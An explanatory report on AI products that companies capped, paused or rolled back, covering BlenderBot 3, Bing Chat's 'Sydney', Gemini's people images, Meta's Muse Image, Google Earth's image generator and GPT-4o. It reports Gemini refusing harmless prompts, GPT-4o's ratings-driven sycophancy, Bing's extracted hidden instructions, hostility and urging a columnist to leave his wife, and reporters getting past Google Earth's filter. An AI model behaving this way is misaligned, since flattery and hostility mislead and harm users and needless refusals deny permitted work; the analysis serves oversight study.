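The BlenderBot 3 demo stayed online for months after the scandal. Popular Science's *Is ChatGPT groundbreaking?*, written after ChatGPT's release, calls BlenderBot "still available" but more constrained than ChatGPT. Meta's Yann LeCun thought the constraints had put people off. He called BlenderBot boring "because it was made safe" and said, as an example, that it changed the subject when users raised religion. Lifeboat Foundation's *Big Tech was moving cautiously on AI. Then came ChatGPT* reproduces his remarks from a newspaper report.

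It is unclear when or why the demo closed. Meta's project page, ParlAI's *BlenderBot 3*, still described it as live in September 2025, but nobody seems to have kept the page up to date, since it also lists as "coming next" data that Meta released in 2023. There is no evidence that Meta closed the demo because of what the bot wrote in its first weekend, so it would be wrong to count it among the products withdrawn after failure.

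Within three days of the launch, Meta decided to leave BlenderBot online. Pineau defended the decision, but who else took part in it is not public. Meta published no rule that would have required it to take the demo down. In its announcement, Meta called 0.0 percent the ideal rate of rude or inappropriate replies but gave no rate at which it would close the demo.

### Bing Chat becomes "Sydney"

Bing Chat answered questions in conversation, drawing on web searches. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft is Slowly Bringing Bing Chat Back* describes its model as a version of OpenAI's model that Microsoft and OpenAI had customized for search. Microsoft opened a limited preview with a waiting list on February 7 and soon had testers in 169 countries.

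Within days of Bing Chat's launch, users got it to reveal its hidden instructions, which included its internal code name, Sydney. Others posted conversations in which it turned hostile. When one user asked for showings of a new *Avatar* film, it told him that the year was still 2022 and called him a bad user when he disagreed. It told Marvin von Hagen, a student who had published its instructions, that its rules mattered more than not harming him.

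The best-known conversation was with Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at *The New York Times*. Over two hours on February 14, the chatbot called itself Sydney, said it loved him and urged him to leave his wife. Roose published his account two days later. According to GeekWire, the exchange disturbed him so much that he could not sleep.

The night before Roose's column appeared, Microsoft had published *The new Bing & Edge*, a post about the preview's first week. Microsoft wrote that the trouble arose in sessions of 15 or more questions, and it suggested two causes. Long sessions could "confuse the model on what questions it is answering", and the model sometimes copied the user's tone. Most people would never see this, the company wrote, because it took a lot of prompting. Microsoft thanked those who had tested the chatbot's limits, some of them in two-hour sessions, and said it might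 add a tool for starting afresh, but it did not mention a cap.

Two days later, on February 17, Microsoft limited everyone to five turns per session and 50 per day, with each turn consisting of one question and one reply. OnMSFT's *Microsoft caps Bing Chats at 50 per day and 5 per session* (2023) links the change to journalists and researchers who had made the chatbot "emotional" or extracted internal information. Microsoft cited user feedback and the confusion in long sessions. Roose's column appeared after the optional tool and before the compulsory cap, so publicity probably hastened the decision, but Microsoft has not confirmed this.

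### How a cap on turns works

"Confused" is a loose word for what happens to a language model in a long conversation. Microsoft did not publish the details of its system, but chatbots of this kind generally work as follows:

1. A user asks a question. The service joins its hidden instructions, the question and any search results into one text, called the context, and the model continues that text with a reply.
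2. When the user asks a second question, the service sends the whole text again with the first reply and the new question added. The model has no other record of the conversation.
3. After 20 questions, most of the context is the conversation itself, and the instructions are a small part of it. If the user has been arguing or flirting, the most likely continuation is more of the same.
4. Every strange reply then becomes part of the context and makes another strange reply more likely.
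5. With a cap, the service stops the session after the fifth turn and clears the context. The next reply starts from the instructions and a single question, so nothing from the earlier argument can influence it.

The five-turn cap does not change the model's weights or prevent faults that appear in the first few turns. Users who knew how had extracted the hidden instructions with a handful of messages, which the cap would still allow.

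The daily cap must have had another purpose, since clearing the context already separates one session from the next. Fifty turns a day allowed ten full sessions, which limited how often one person could try to provoke the model. Microsoft gave no separate reason for the daily cap. It said that the vast majority of users found their answers within five turns and that only about 1 percent of conversations had 50 or more messages. Fifty messages are about 25 turns, so the 1 percent figure leaves out conversations of six to 24 turns, which the session cap also cut short.

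### Six increases in five weeks

Microsoft began to loosen the caps after four days. It wrote that users had asked for longer chats and that it was working on a way to bring them back "responsibly". Neowin's *Bing Chat now supports 100 daily turns in Microsoft's latest update* (2023) reports that a few days later Microsoft stopped counting ordinary searches against the chat allowance. Microsoft also gave users a choice of tone, from "Precise" to "Creative", and a counter showing how many turns they had used.

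Microsoft next raised the limit to eight turns per session, as Neowin's *Bing Chat now has eight turns for each session* (2023) reports, and also tried to fix the confusion. According to gHacks' *Microsoft pumps Bing Chat sessions to 8 turns*, Microsoft had begun to tag the text in the context so that the model could distinguish the user's words from search results and from its own earlier replies.

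In March, Microsoft executive Yusuf Mehdi tweeted that steady progress on quality was "giving us confidence to expand the testing" (quoted in Digital Trends, 2023). Pureinfotech's *Microsoft ups Bing AI chats per session and day limits* (2023) lists the later increases. Michael Schechter, a Microsoft vice president, confirmed the increase at the end of March (Tech Newsday, *Microsoft increases Bing Chat's session limit*, 2023).

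| Date in 2023 | Turns per session | Turns per day | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 17 | 5 | 50 | OnMSFT |
| February 21 | 6 | 60 | Tom's Hardware |
| February 24 | 6 | 100 | Neowin |
| March 4 | 8 | 100 | Neowin |
| March 8 | 10 | 120 | Digital Trends |
| March 14 | 15 | 150 | Pureinfotech |
| March 25 | 20 | 200 | Pureinfotech |

Microsoft first set the session cap at a third of the length at which it had noticed trouble. By the end of March the cap was well above the length where trouble had appeared, so the company must have been relying on its other changes to prevent hostile replies. It did not publish the number of hostile replies at each stage, so outsiders cannot tell how much the tags, the tone settings or changes to the model contributed. On May 4, Microsoft (2023) dropped the waiting list and opened the preview to everyone.

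### Warnings from India

Microsoft had some notice of the problem before February. After the launch, it said Sydney was an old code name for a chat feature based on earlier models, which it had begun testing in India in late 2020. In November 2022, more than two months before the preview opened, a user in India complained about the chatbot on Microsoft's support forum. The user pasted in a conversation in which the chatbot was rude and, when threatened with a report, said that reporting it would be useless. The post was public but attracted little attention until people looked into Sydney's history in February. It is not known whether anyone working on Bing had read it.

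Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to review new models for major risks before their public release. In a June 2024 *New York Times* report, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said he had been told that Microsoft tested a new version of Bing in India in 2022 without the board's approval, and that some OpenAI employees believed it contained the then unreleased GPT-4. He said the board learned of the test from reports that Bing was behaving strangely toward users, and then did nothing to stop the wider release.

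Microsoft at first denied that the Indian tests had used any OpenAI model, and said that a predecessor of the board had approved the version it released in early 2023. Its spokesman Frank Shaw later corrected the denial, acknowledging that Bing had run small tests that mixed in results from an early version of what became GPT-4, and that the board had not reviewed them beforehand. The correction supports the central part of Kokotajlo's account, but it does not establish that the rude replies in November came from that model, since Microsoft was also testing older ones.

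Kokotajlo described the board's task as approving models before release. No published rule set out what the board or Microsoft should do if a model misbehaved afterwards, such as how many hostile conversations would require a cap or a shutdown. Microsoft announced the caps in its own name, ten days after the launch and within a week of the first widely shared hostile replies. The company did not say who had ordered the caps or whether OpenAI had a say in the decision. Counting from the complaint from India, the response took nearly three months.

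### A limit or a switch-off

Both companies argued that they could not learn enough in a laboratory. Microsoft wrote that building a product like Bing "can't be done solely in the lab", and Meta's results give that argument some support. Xu and colleagues found that a small BlenderBot's automatic scores improved when they trained it on the demo's conversations, with the reward model's ratings, but not when they trained it on additional public dialogue datasets. Training the safety classifier on examples from the demo also made it far better at detecting unsafe messages there.

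Meta could, however, have closed the demo while it trained the new model, because its main experiments used conversations from the first 15 weeks. It would then have lost the chance to test the improved version on visitors, which it did in 957 conversations.

A limit also lets people who have no trouble with a product keep using it. In the first week, 71 percent of the ratings that testers gave Bing's AI answers were positive. Shutting Bing Chat down would have taken those answers away because of conversations that most testers never had. Keeping it online under a cap also let Microsoft raise the limit gradually and observe the effects.

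The case for switching off a chatbot is strongest when the company can't measure the harm. Meta defended BlenderBot with a count of flags, but if the crowdworkers were right, that count missed more than nine in ten inappropriate messages. A company that relies on such a count may not notice its product getting worse. Meanwhile, the research exposes users to harmful replies. BlenderBot's visitors had at least ticked a box acknowledging this, but Bing's testers had signed up for a search engine.

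A limit works only if it restricts what causes the fault. Bing's declarations of love came from long sessions, so capping session length was a sensible remedy. The same cap would have been useless for Galactica, which could invent a paper in its first answer, and for Tay, which could repeat a slur in public after one message. It would probably have done little for BlenderBot either, because its adversarial conversations were hardly longer than ordinary ones, averaging 25 messages compared with 22.

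Capping the length of Bing Chat's conversations was a better choice than taking it offline, but Microsoft did it late. It could have opened the preview with the five-turn limit it imposed on February 17, then raised the limit as its confidence grew, as it later did. By Microsoft's own figures, most users would hardly have noticed the limit.

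## Turning off one feature: Gemini's pictures of people, Meta's Muse Image and Google Earth

A company can also turn off only the function that failed and leave the rest of the product running. Google did this in February 2024, when it stopped its chatbot Gemini from drawing people, and again in July 2026, when it took an image generator out of Google Earth a day after adding it. Three weeks before the Google Earth pause, Meta removed a function that let people make AI pictures from strangers' Instagram accounts.

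| | Gemini | Muse Image | Google Earth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function | Pictures of people | Pictures based on other people's Instagram accounts | Pictures drawn over satellite views |
| Launch | Early February 2024 | July 7, 2026 | July 30, 2026 |
| Withdrawal | February 22, 2024 | July 10, 2026 | July 31, 2026 |
| What kept running | The chatbot and its other pictures | The rest of Muse Image | The map and its real imagery |

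### Why Gemini drew a female pope

Gemini users typed a description, and a separate model called Imagen 2 drew it. NPR's *Google CEO Pichai says Gemini's AI image results "offended our users"* describes some of the pictures that spread on social media: Black Founding Fathers, a female pope and a dark-skinned Nazi-era German soldier.

They resulted from an attempt to fix an older problem. An image generator learns from a large collection of captioned pictures, and researchers have found that many such collections contain mostly white people, or show most doctors as men. If nine in ten of the doctors in a collection are men, a model that reproduces its data will draw a man nine times out of ten when asked for a doctor. Axios' *Google pauses AI image generation after diversity controversies* describes earlier generators that drew chief executives as white men. Google also had reason to be careful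 because its photo-sorting software had once labeled Black people as gorillas.

Google therefore tuned Gemini to show a range of people. Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president, defended that aim the day after the pause in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024). He wrote that Google has users all over the world, and that someone who asks for football players probably doesn't want them all to have the same ethnicity. He blamed the failure on two faults.

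One problem was that the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". Sometimes the prompt specifies who to show, as in Raghavan's example of "a white veterinarian with a dog". In other cases the historical setting determines this, even if the prompt doesn't mention skin color or sex. Axios contrasts a request for a judge, where variety is welcome, with a request for a judge from the 18th century. To treat the two differently, a system needs information about 18th-century courts and has to apply it when it is relevant. Gemini also sometimes failed at the easier task of following an explicit request, showing gay couples to users who asked for straight ones.

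The other fault was excessive caution. Raghavan wrote that "over time" the model had begun to refuse harmless prompts because it misclassified them as sensitive. He did not explain how this happened or say whether it began before the launch. According to NPR, Gemini often blocked requests for pictures of white people. A user who had just received a picture of a Black Founding Father and was then refused a white one could easily mistake the two faults for a single policy.

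Raghavan did not say what kind of "tuning" Google had done. NPR calls it fine-tuning, but the word could also mean hidden instructions that the system adds to a user's request, which Google could have changed much faster.

### From complaint to pause

Google acknowledged on Wednesday, February 21, that Gemini was "missing the mark". It announced the pause on Thursday, about three weeks after the launch, and published Raghavan's explanation on Friday. The date the first pictures went viral is less certain, so the exact number of days between the first public report and the pause is unknown.

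The loudest criticism came from the political right. Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the rival chatbot Grok, called Gemini's errors "racist and anti-civilizational", and the *New York Post* was among those that accused Google of being "woke". Conservative commentators saw a bias against white people. They were right about the pictures and the refusals, which Google did not dispute, but they had much less evidence that Google wanted Gemini to behave this way. Raghavan denied that Google had meant Gemini to refuse pictures of any group, and Google wanted to please users everywhere, so it had little to gain from a picture of a soldier that offended nearly all of them.

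Google stopped Gemini from generating any pictures of people, including football players, for whom the tuning worked as intended, but left its chat running. This was reasonable because Google could not list in advance every prompt for which variety would be wrong, but it could tell fairly reliably whether a prompt asked for a person.

Gemini's written answers were drawing complaints at the same time. Asked whether libertarians or Stalin had done more harm, it said this was difficult to say. Google did not pause text, which would have left little of Gemini. When NPR later asked the same question, Gemini answered that Stalin was responsible for millions of deaths, so Google had apparently made an ordinary fix.

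### Pichai's memo and a six-month pause

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, conceded more than Raghavan had when he wrote to employees on February 27. He said some of Gemini's responses had "offended our users and shown bias" and called this "completely unacceptable". He promised to change the company's structure and product guidelines, and to bring in "improved launch processes, robust evals and red-teaming". Evals, or evaluations, are standard sets of prompts that a developer uses to score a model before release.

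The testing measures on Pichai's list were all meant to catch faults before launch. He did not say what would require Google to turn off a feature after launch, or who would decide. Raghavan had promised "extensive testing" before Gemini drew people again, but did not say what results it would need to pass. Microsoft's Peter Lee had likewise set no test for Tay's return.

Pichai expected to relaunch the feature within weeks, but it took six months. On August 28, 2024, Google announced that Gemini would generate pictures of people again using a newer model, Imagen 3, at first only in English and for paying subscribers. Google said it had made technical improvements to the product and had worked on its evaluation sets and red-teaming. Gemini would still refuse photorealistic pictures of identifiable people and any pictures of minors. By starting with a small group, which it could also have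 done in February, Google could find remaining errors before most users saw them.

### Muse Image and other people's faces

Meta's 2026 feature let people make pictures of identifiable people. It used Muse Image, the first image model from the company's Meta Superintelligence Labs division, which could combine several photos into a new picture. Users of the Meta AI chatbot could upload the photos themselves, or type @ and the name of a public Instagram account to put its owner in the picture.

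Axios' *Meta's new AI image maker draws fire over consent* (2026) reports that the feature worked with any adult's public account unless the owner had opted out, and that Meta did not notify people when somebody used their likeness. The Identity Theft Resource Center's *The Weekly Breach Breakdown* describes a test in which a reporter at the technology site CNET took less than a minute to make an image of a pirate with a colleague's face, which the colleague only learned about when someone told her.

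Those two choices made each other worse. An opt-out protects only people who know about it, and without a notice after the first picture, an Instagram user who missed the news that week had no way to learn about the setting. Opting out may also have come too late for existing pictures. The law firm CMS notes in *Meta's Muse image rollout shows why transparency matters in AI* (2026) that it was uncertain whether Meta would keep or delete them.

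Groups that rarely campaign together objected to the feature. The consumer group Public Citizen called it an "egregious invasion" of privacy. The talent agency CAA wanted "clear, documented consent" before anyone used a person's likeness. An analyst at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said such a setting "should absolutely be opt-in" (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Privacy advocates fret over Meta image tool that works on public accounts*). On July 9, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA advised its members and all other Instagram users to turn the feature off.

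Meta replied that Muse Image had protections against violent, sexual or defamatory pictures of real people. But the complaint was about consent, and the colleague had not agreed to the pirate picture, even though it was none of those things. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse Image and Muse Video* (2026), pictures made in the Meta AI app carried an invisible watermark that survived cropping and screenshots. Better labeling would not have helped either, because labels can show viewers that a picture is artificial but don't give the person in it a say in whether it is made.

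### How long the Instagram feature lasted

The feature lasted just over three days by Meta's own timestamps, though Stan (2026) reports a week in *Big Tech keeps shipping AI features it has to yank days later*. Meta published *Introducing Muse Image* (2026) at 11:05 a.m. Pacific time on Tuesday, July 7, and added a notice at 3:45 p.m. on Friday, July 10, that the feature was "no longer available". Meta may have turned the feature off before it posted the notice.

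Reports also differ on how much Meta removed. The Identity Theft Resource Center wrote that Meta had pulled Muse Image from Instagram entirely. But Meta's updated announcement drops only the @-mentions. It still lists more than 30 AI effects for Instagram Stories and plans to bring Muse Image to Facebook, Messenger and advertisers.

Meta said in its notice that it had "heard the feedback that this feature missed the mark", almost the same words Google had used about Gemini. Meta thus gave public criticism as its reason, and nothing known contradicts that. Before the removal, Alexandr Wang, who heads Meta Superintelligence Labs, had told Axios that the company was "being thoughtful about what the next steps for that product should be". Meta did not say whether Wang or someone above him decided to remove the feature, and it cited no rule requiring the removal.

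Unlike Google in 2024, Meta did not promise to bring the feature back. *Meta scraps AI image feature days after launch following privacy backlash*, by Bueno Rebolledo and Dey of Reuters, describes it as discontinued. Meta could have kept the feature and asked each account owner for permission first, as CAA and the Electronic Frontier Foundation wanted. It did not explain why it rejected that option. A likely reason is that few account owners would have agreed, which would have made the feature dull. SAG-AFTRA welcomed the removal as "the responsible thing to do".

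### A picture generator inside a map

Open-source investigators check news against public material such as videos, photos and satellite images, and many rely on Google Earth. If a video is supposed to show a burning warehouse in a certain town, they can compare its roofs and roads with those in Google Earth. Jake Godin, a researcher at the investigative group Bellingcat, told NPR in *Google pauses AI satellite images, after fears of deepfakes in the sky* (2026) that satellite imagery had been "kind of a safe bet" for verification because it was hard to fake.

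On July 30, 2026, Google added a "create image" button to the web version of Google Earth worldwide. Product manager Bryan Horowitz introduced it in a blog post, *Transform any place with Nano Banana in Google Earth* (Horowitz, 2026), which told users to "type whatever you want to see" and did not mention misuse. He suggested that teachers could show Pompeii as it was before the eruption and that architects could fill an empty lot in Tokyo with shops.

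According to Google's help page, *Generate images with Nano Banana (Experimental)*, Google Earth captured the current map view when a user clicked the button. The user then described a change, and the image model Nano Banana 2 redrew the view to include it. Further requests could refine the result. Because the model started from a real view, the surrounding streets, fields and coastlines could stay the same and would then match the map if an investigator compared them.

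Henk van Ess, a Dutch specialist in online research, tried it that evening. He placed refugees at the Mexican border, a nuclear plant in Iran, a crash in Amsterdam and a bomb crater at a hospital in Gaza, using one sentence for each. "Nothing was refused," he told NPR. His post on X received more than 2.4 million views, according to The National's *Google 'rolls back' controversial Google Earth AI feature* (2026).

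Others easily repeated the experiment. The news agency AFP, whose report appears in The Straits Times' *‘Irresponsible’: Google rolls back new satellite image AI tool after backlash* (2026), faked images of a bomb crater in Russia, an Islamic State training ground in Syria, a nuclear site in Iran, an explosion in Paris, floods across Bangladesh and a migrant caravan at the US border. It also faked a suspicious warehouse full of vans in the US state of Georgia, where Donald Trump has falsely alleged widespread election fraud. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Google Introduces Deepfake Satellite Imagery* (2026), a nuclear weapons researcher put a fake Russian missile silo next to a real one and invited readers to tell them apart.

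The investigators had some reason to fear the fakes themselves. AFP recalls that an AI picture of an explosion at the Pentagon briefly moved the markets in 2023. Early in the US war with Iran, Iranian media carried false satellite pictures of damage to an American base in Bahrain. Whoever made those did so without the new button, apparently by combining Google Earth images with Google's AI. Godin complained that Google had now reduced the work to one step, so there would be more fakes.

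They were also worried about what would happen to real images. A government that has bombed a school can dismiss the satellite picture as AI even if nobody has faked one. Van Ess said an official who does this doesn't need the tool: "He needs everyone to know the tool exists." Withdrawing the feature does little about this, because people will remember that it existed. Axios' *Google yanks satellite image editor after deepfake outcry* (2026) reports that the popular X account OSINTtechnical claimed "immediate, catastrophic damage" to the credibility of satellite imagery. That claim is too strong, because nobody could have measured the damage in a day and AI fakes of satellite views were already circulating. But Google had given doubters a better argument, since the fakes now came from "inside the thing people use to check whether pictures are true", in van Ess's words.

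### Google's first defense

Google defended the feature at first. It wrote on X that it took misinformation seriously, prevented "image creation on harmful topics" and marked every image with SynthID, an invisible watermark that its own software can detect. Anyone unsure about a picture could check it with the Gemini app or Google Lens. Google also linked to its usage policy, which forbids misleading activities.

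Critics had an answer to each point:

- Reporters were still getting supposedly forbidden pictures. Tech Brew's *Google Earth, now with a side of potentially harmful fantasy* obtained a nuclear plant in Iran the day after the launch.
- A SynthID check takes effort. The Federation of American Scientists argued that Google was shifting the work of verification onto people who, scrolling past a shocking picture, were never going to do it.
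- According to a note that appeared beneath Google's post on X, the watermark covered only the parts that AI had drawn, less than 25 percent of the image in tested examples. The rest was real satellite imagery.
- A usage policy restrains only people who mean to obey it.

The pictures also carried a visible mark, which Tech Brew saw and found easy to crop out. Hong (2026), in *Google quietly discontinues its Earth AI feature a day after its rollout*, wrote that Google had used only digital watermarks, but the help page also describes a visible one. Emily Black, a computer scientist at New York University, told Hong that even a clear label may not be enough. In her group's research, ordinary warnings often failed to stop people from following a chatbot's harmful advice. That research concerns text, so it is only indirect evidence about pictures.

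Google had one more safeguard, which it did not stress in public. Users could save a picture only inside their own Google Earth projects and could not download it or share it elsewhere, though a screenshot was an obvious way around this.

On Friday, July 31, Google gave in and said it was "rolling back this feature" while it worked on "stronger guardrails". It said that geospatial professionals had found the feature useful, but that people were sharing screenshots that "appear to violate our policies". This was a feature pause rather than a rollback, because Google removed the button and did not restore an earlier model. NPR had reported the removal by 2:15 p.m. Eastern time, about a day after the launch and less than a day after van Ess's first post. Google did not name the person who made the decision or cite any rule that required it. Hong asked whether the feature would return, but the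 company had not answered by August 7.

No regulator is known to have ordered any of these three withdrawals, although regulators did intervene over Grok's image tool. Stan notes that EU rules on labeling AI content were due to take effect on August 2, two days after Google's pause. Those rules would not necessarily have helped. Google's invisible watermark was its way of complying with such rules, and a product can meet a labeling requirement and still produce the pictures that alarmed the investigators.

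### Misuse of a feature that worked

Unlike Gemini's image function, which gave people pictures they had not asked for, Google Earth's gave them what they requested, and in that sense it worked as built. Google described the problem as misuse, as Microsoft had done with Tay and Yann LeCun with Galactica. That defense is weaker for Google Earth than for Tay or Galactica. Tay's attackers had to find a trick, whereas van Ess followed Horowitz's instructions and typed what he wanted to see. The filter that was supposed to block harmful topics also plainly failed.

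Filtering these requests was hard because the same prompt for a picture of a flooded district might come from a teacher explaining climate change or from someone who wants to start a panic. A crater is harmless in a cartoon, but at the location of a real hospital in Gaza it amounts to a false news report. Filters designed for general image generators look for violence, nudity and famous faces, but most of the pictures that alarmed investigators contained none of these. If Google wants to bring the feature back, it might do better to change how the pictures look, for instance by drawing them as obvious sketches. An architect could still use a sketch of a shopping district, and few people would mistake a sketch of a missile silo for a real image.

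### Could the tests promised in 2024 have caught it?

Pichai had promised better evaluations, red-teaming and launch processes two and a half years earlier, but he was talking about Gemini, and it is not clear how much of that promise reached the Google Earth team. The three measures would also not have been equally useful.

The kind of evaluation Gemini needed would probably have missed the problem. It checks whether a picture matches the request, for example whether a prompt for an 18th-century judge produces a plausible one. It would therefore pass a realistic picture of a nuclear plant in Iran, and a model that did better on the test would have made the feature more dangerous.

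Red-teaming should have found the problem within minutes. Van Ess needed one sentence for each fake, and reporters at several news organizations reproduced his results in a day without special skill. On the day of the launch, Evan Hill, a visual investigator at *The Washington Post*, wondered "how or if this idea was red teamed internally". Google has not said. Possibly nobody tried such prompts, or testers may have reported the results and somebody decided to launch anyway.

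The ban on downloads makes the second possibility hard to dismiss. Architects were supposed to use the tool for client presentations, so the ban would be odd unless somebody at Google had worried about where the pictures would go. Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky drew the same inference from Tay's filters. Here the evidence is only suggestive, since Google may have left out downloads simply because the feature was experimental.

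If testers did warn of the problem, the weak point was the launch process. Red-teaming only helps if someone has the authority to delay a launch over the problems it finds. A better process would also have included finding out who already depended on the product. Google could have learned from a single conversation with Bellingcat or a similar group how investigators used Google Earth and what they would think of a button that generated made-up content.

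None of this would have helped with Muse Image, even if Meta had made the same promises. The @-mentions worked as Meta designed them to, and no test could have revealed that account owners had not given permission, because Meta had chosen not to ask them. Meta misjudged how people would react, which it could have found out before July 7 by asking a few hundred Instagram users, or SAG-AFTRA.

### What a pause costs

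Neither Google nor Meta said how much these withdrawals would cost when announcing them, but what each company kept gives some idea. When Microsoft switched off Tay, it had no product left. Google went without pictures of people for six months in 2024, but its chatbot could still compete with ChatGPT. Taking all of Gemini offline for that long would have been a far larger loss, and Google would have been under heavy pressure to bring it back before it was ready. Meta could still go ahead with its plans to offer Muse Image to advertisers within weeks. Switching off all of Google Earth would have made no sense, because it would have taken the map away from the people who were complaining.

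A company can easily pause a failed feature only if it can separate that feature from the rest of the product. Google Earth had worked for two decades without a picture generator and could do so again once Google removed the button. Pausing Gemini's pictures of people was harder because Google had to keep identifying which picture requests involved people. Tay's replies were the whole product, so Microsoft could not turn them off and keep the rest running.

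How quickly people notice and complain seems to affect the speed of a withdrawal at least as much as how much it disrupts the company. Microsoft switched off all of Tay in 16 hours, sooner than Google removed one button from Google Earth, and the Gemini pause came three weeks after launch, so these cases don't establish that companies act faster when a withdrawal is less disruptive. Easy pauses may also make companies less careful before launch. If a bad launch means only one embarrassing day for Google, the company has less reason to spend a month on testing. Stan's headline about features that Big Tech "has to yank days later" suggests that the pattern was already familiar by August 2026.

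The company's losses also don't include the harm to other people. The woman with the pirate's face had no say, and investigators may have to defend real satellite images against claims that Google's AI made them. Ross Burley, who runs the Centre for Information Resilience in London, told AFP that trust built over decades "could be irrevocably damaged overnight".

Pausing a feature can also leave the underlying ability in place. Muse Image still accepts uploaded photos, so a user can presumably save a stranger's picture from Instagram and upload it, which takes a little more effort than typing an @. Google removed Nano Banana from Google Earth but not from Gemini. Anyone can still make a false satellite picture by taking a screenshot of the map and asking a chatbot to alter it. Somebody apparently faked the damage in Bahrain this way before Google Earth had the button.

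## Going back to an earlier version: GPT-4o and Grok

A chatbot's manner affects every reply, so a company can't pause it the way Google paused Gemini's pictures of people, but it can go back to an earlier version. OpenAI did this in April 2025, after an update made ChatGPT flatter its users. In July 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI deleted instructions that had led its chatbot Grok to praise Hitler. A month later OpenAI removed GPT-4o, the model it had rolled back in April, from ChatGPT, and restored it within two days because users protested.

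### How ratings taught GPT-4o to flatter

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in ChatGPT in May 2024 and kept updating it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the longer of the company's two accounts of the episode, describes how it makes an update:

1. OpenAI takes a base model and fine-tunes it on good replies that people or other models have written.
2. It gives the model prompts and has it write new replies.
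3. It scores the replies with several "reward signals". One signal may measure whether a reply is correct, another whether it is safe, and another whether users like it.
4. It adjusts the weights to make high-scoring replies more likely.

The model learns whatever the combined score favors, so the balance between the signals matters a great deal. The April update added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks of ChatGPT users. Suppose somebody asks whether to open a café that serves soggy cereal. With invented scores, two possible replies might compare like this:

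| Reply | Main signal | User ratings | Main signal alone | 60% main signal, 40% ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The café will probably fail | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| The café could do well | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.66 |

The frank reply scores higher on the main signal alone, but the flattering one scores higher once ratings make up 40 percent of the score. Training then makes flattery more likely on other subjects too. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a *New York Times* investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), reports that a user did ask ChatGPT the cereal question as a joke after the update, and it answered that the idea "has potential".

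AI researchers call this fault sycophancy, which means pleasing people at the expense of truth or good advice. The new version's compliments were harmless, but OpenAI wrote that it also validated doubts, fueled anger and urged people to act on impulse.

OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". People usually rate a reply soon after reading it, before they can know whether the advice was good. In the longer account, OpenAI said that several changes, including better use of ChatGPT's memory and fresher data, had each looked beneficial in separate tests. The company believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

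Meta had also used visitors' ratings to improve BlenderBot 3, but first discarded those from unreliable users. Similar screening would not have helped much with GPT-4o, because it filters out insincere ratings, such as those from trolls, and people who click thumbs-up on a compliment usually mean it.

### What OpenAI knew before the launch

OpenAI had several kinds of evidence about the update, and they disagreed:

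- Offline tests on subjects such as mathematics and coding generally looked good.
- Safety tests, which could block a launch, looked mainly for harm that a malicious user might do. None of the tests that OpenAI ran before releasing a model measured sycophancy.
- In an A/B test, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of other users. They seemed to like it, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries add that they were more likely to return daily.
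- Some expert testers, who spend long sessions talking to each new model, said that it "felt" slightly off.

OpenAI and its employees gave different accounts of the expert testers' warning. OpenAI wrote that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. But employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, had found the new version too eager to validate users and keep them talking. Three of them said the team had opened a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. The accounts could both be true if that discussion never made it into the formal test results, but then OpenAI would have had a clearer warning than it admitted.

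OpenAI launched the update anyway because of "the positive signals from the users who tried out the model", and later said this was the wrong call. It did not say who made the decision. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, was overseeing the update, and the rate at which people returned to the chatbot had become an important measure for the product team.

The user data favored launching the model, though a few OpenAI staff were uneasy. But the A/B test was not an independent check, because OpenAI had trained the model partly on what users liked and then tested whether users liked it. A flattering model would do well at both. A dedicated test for sycophancy might have settled whether to launch. OpenAI's published rules for its models already discouraged sycophancy, and its competitor Anthropic had built such a test in 2022.

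### Five days from release to rollback

OpenAI began releasing the GPT-4o update on Thursday, April 24, 2025, and finished on Friday. Users complained right away. The company watched their feedback and its own data over the weekend, and on Sunday it decided to return to the earlier version.

Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, which reduced much of the flattery without changing the model's weights. On Monday it started restoring the previous version. This took about 24 hours, so the rollback was complete on about Tuesday, April 29, five days after the first users got the update and two days after the decision. OpenAI said it needed the time to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, so it makes sense that the company did not want to swap the model everywhere at once.

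The version OpenAI restored, known internally as GG and released in late March, was also sycophantic. Chief executive Sam Altman acknowledged on X that "the last couple of" updates, which included GG, had made ChatGPT too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI kept GG because going back further would have lost GG's improvements in mathematics, science and coding. OpenAI described the restored version as "more balanced", which was true compared with the update, but it still flattered its hundreds of millions of users.

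The earlier behavior had produced warning signs too. In March, Altman and other executives received a flood of emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as nobody else ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe to them. Altman asked colleagues to look into it.

OpenAI is not known to have had a rule that required the rollback. Users' complaints and the company's own monitoring prompted it, and staff judged that the model was not meeting expectations. Afterwards OpenAI wrote a rule for launches. It promised to treat problems with a model's behavior, including hallucination, deception, reliability and personality, as possible reasons to block a release, and to act on rough measurements or testers' impressions "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". Under that rule, the Model Behavior team's doubts could have stopped the April update. The rule did not set a level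 of sycophancy at which OpenAI would have to withdraw a version already in use.

### Grok and "white genocide"

Grok answers people in public on Musk's social network X, where anyone can type @grok in a post and get a reply in the same thread. People can also talk to it privately.

Grok's system prompt had already caused trouble twice in 2025. In February, users found an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Fortune (2025) reported that xAI engineer Igor Babuschkin blamed a new employee and said the company had removed the line as soon as people pointed it out.

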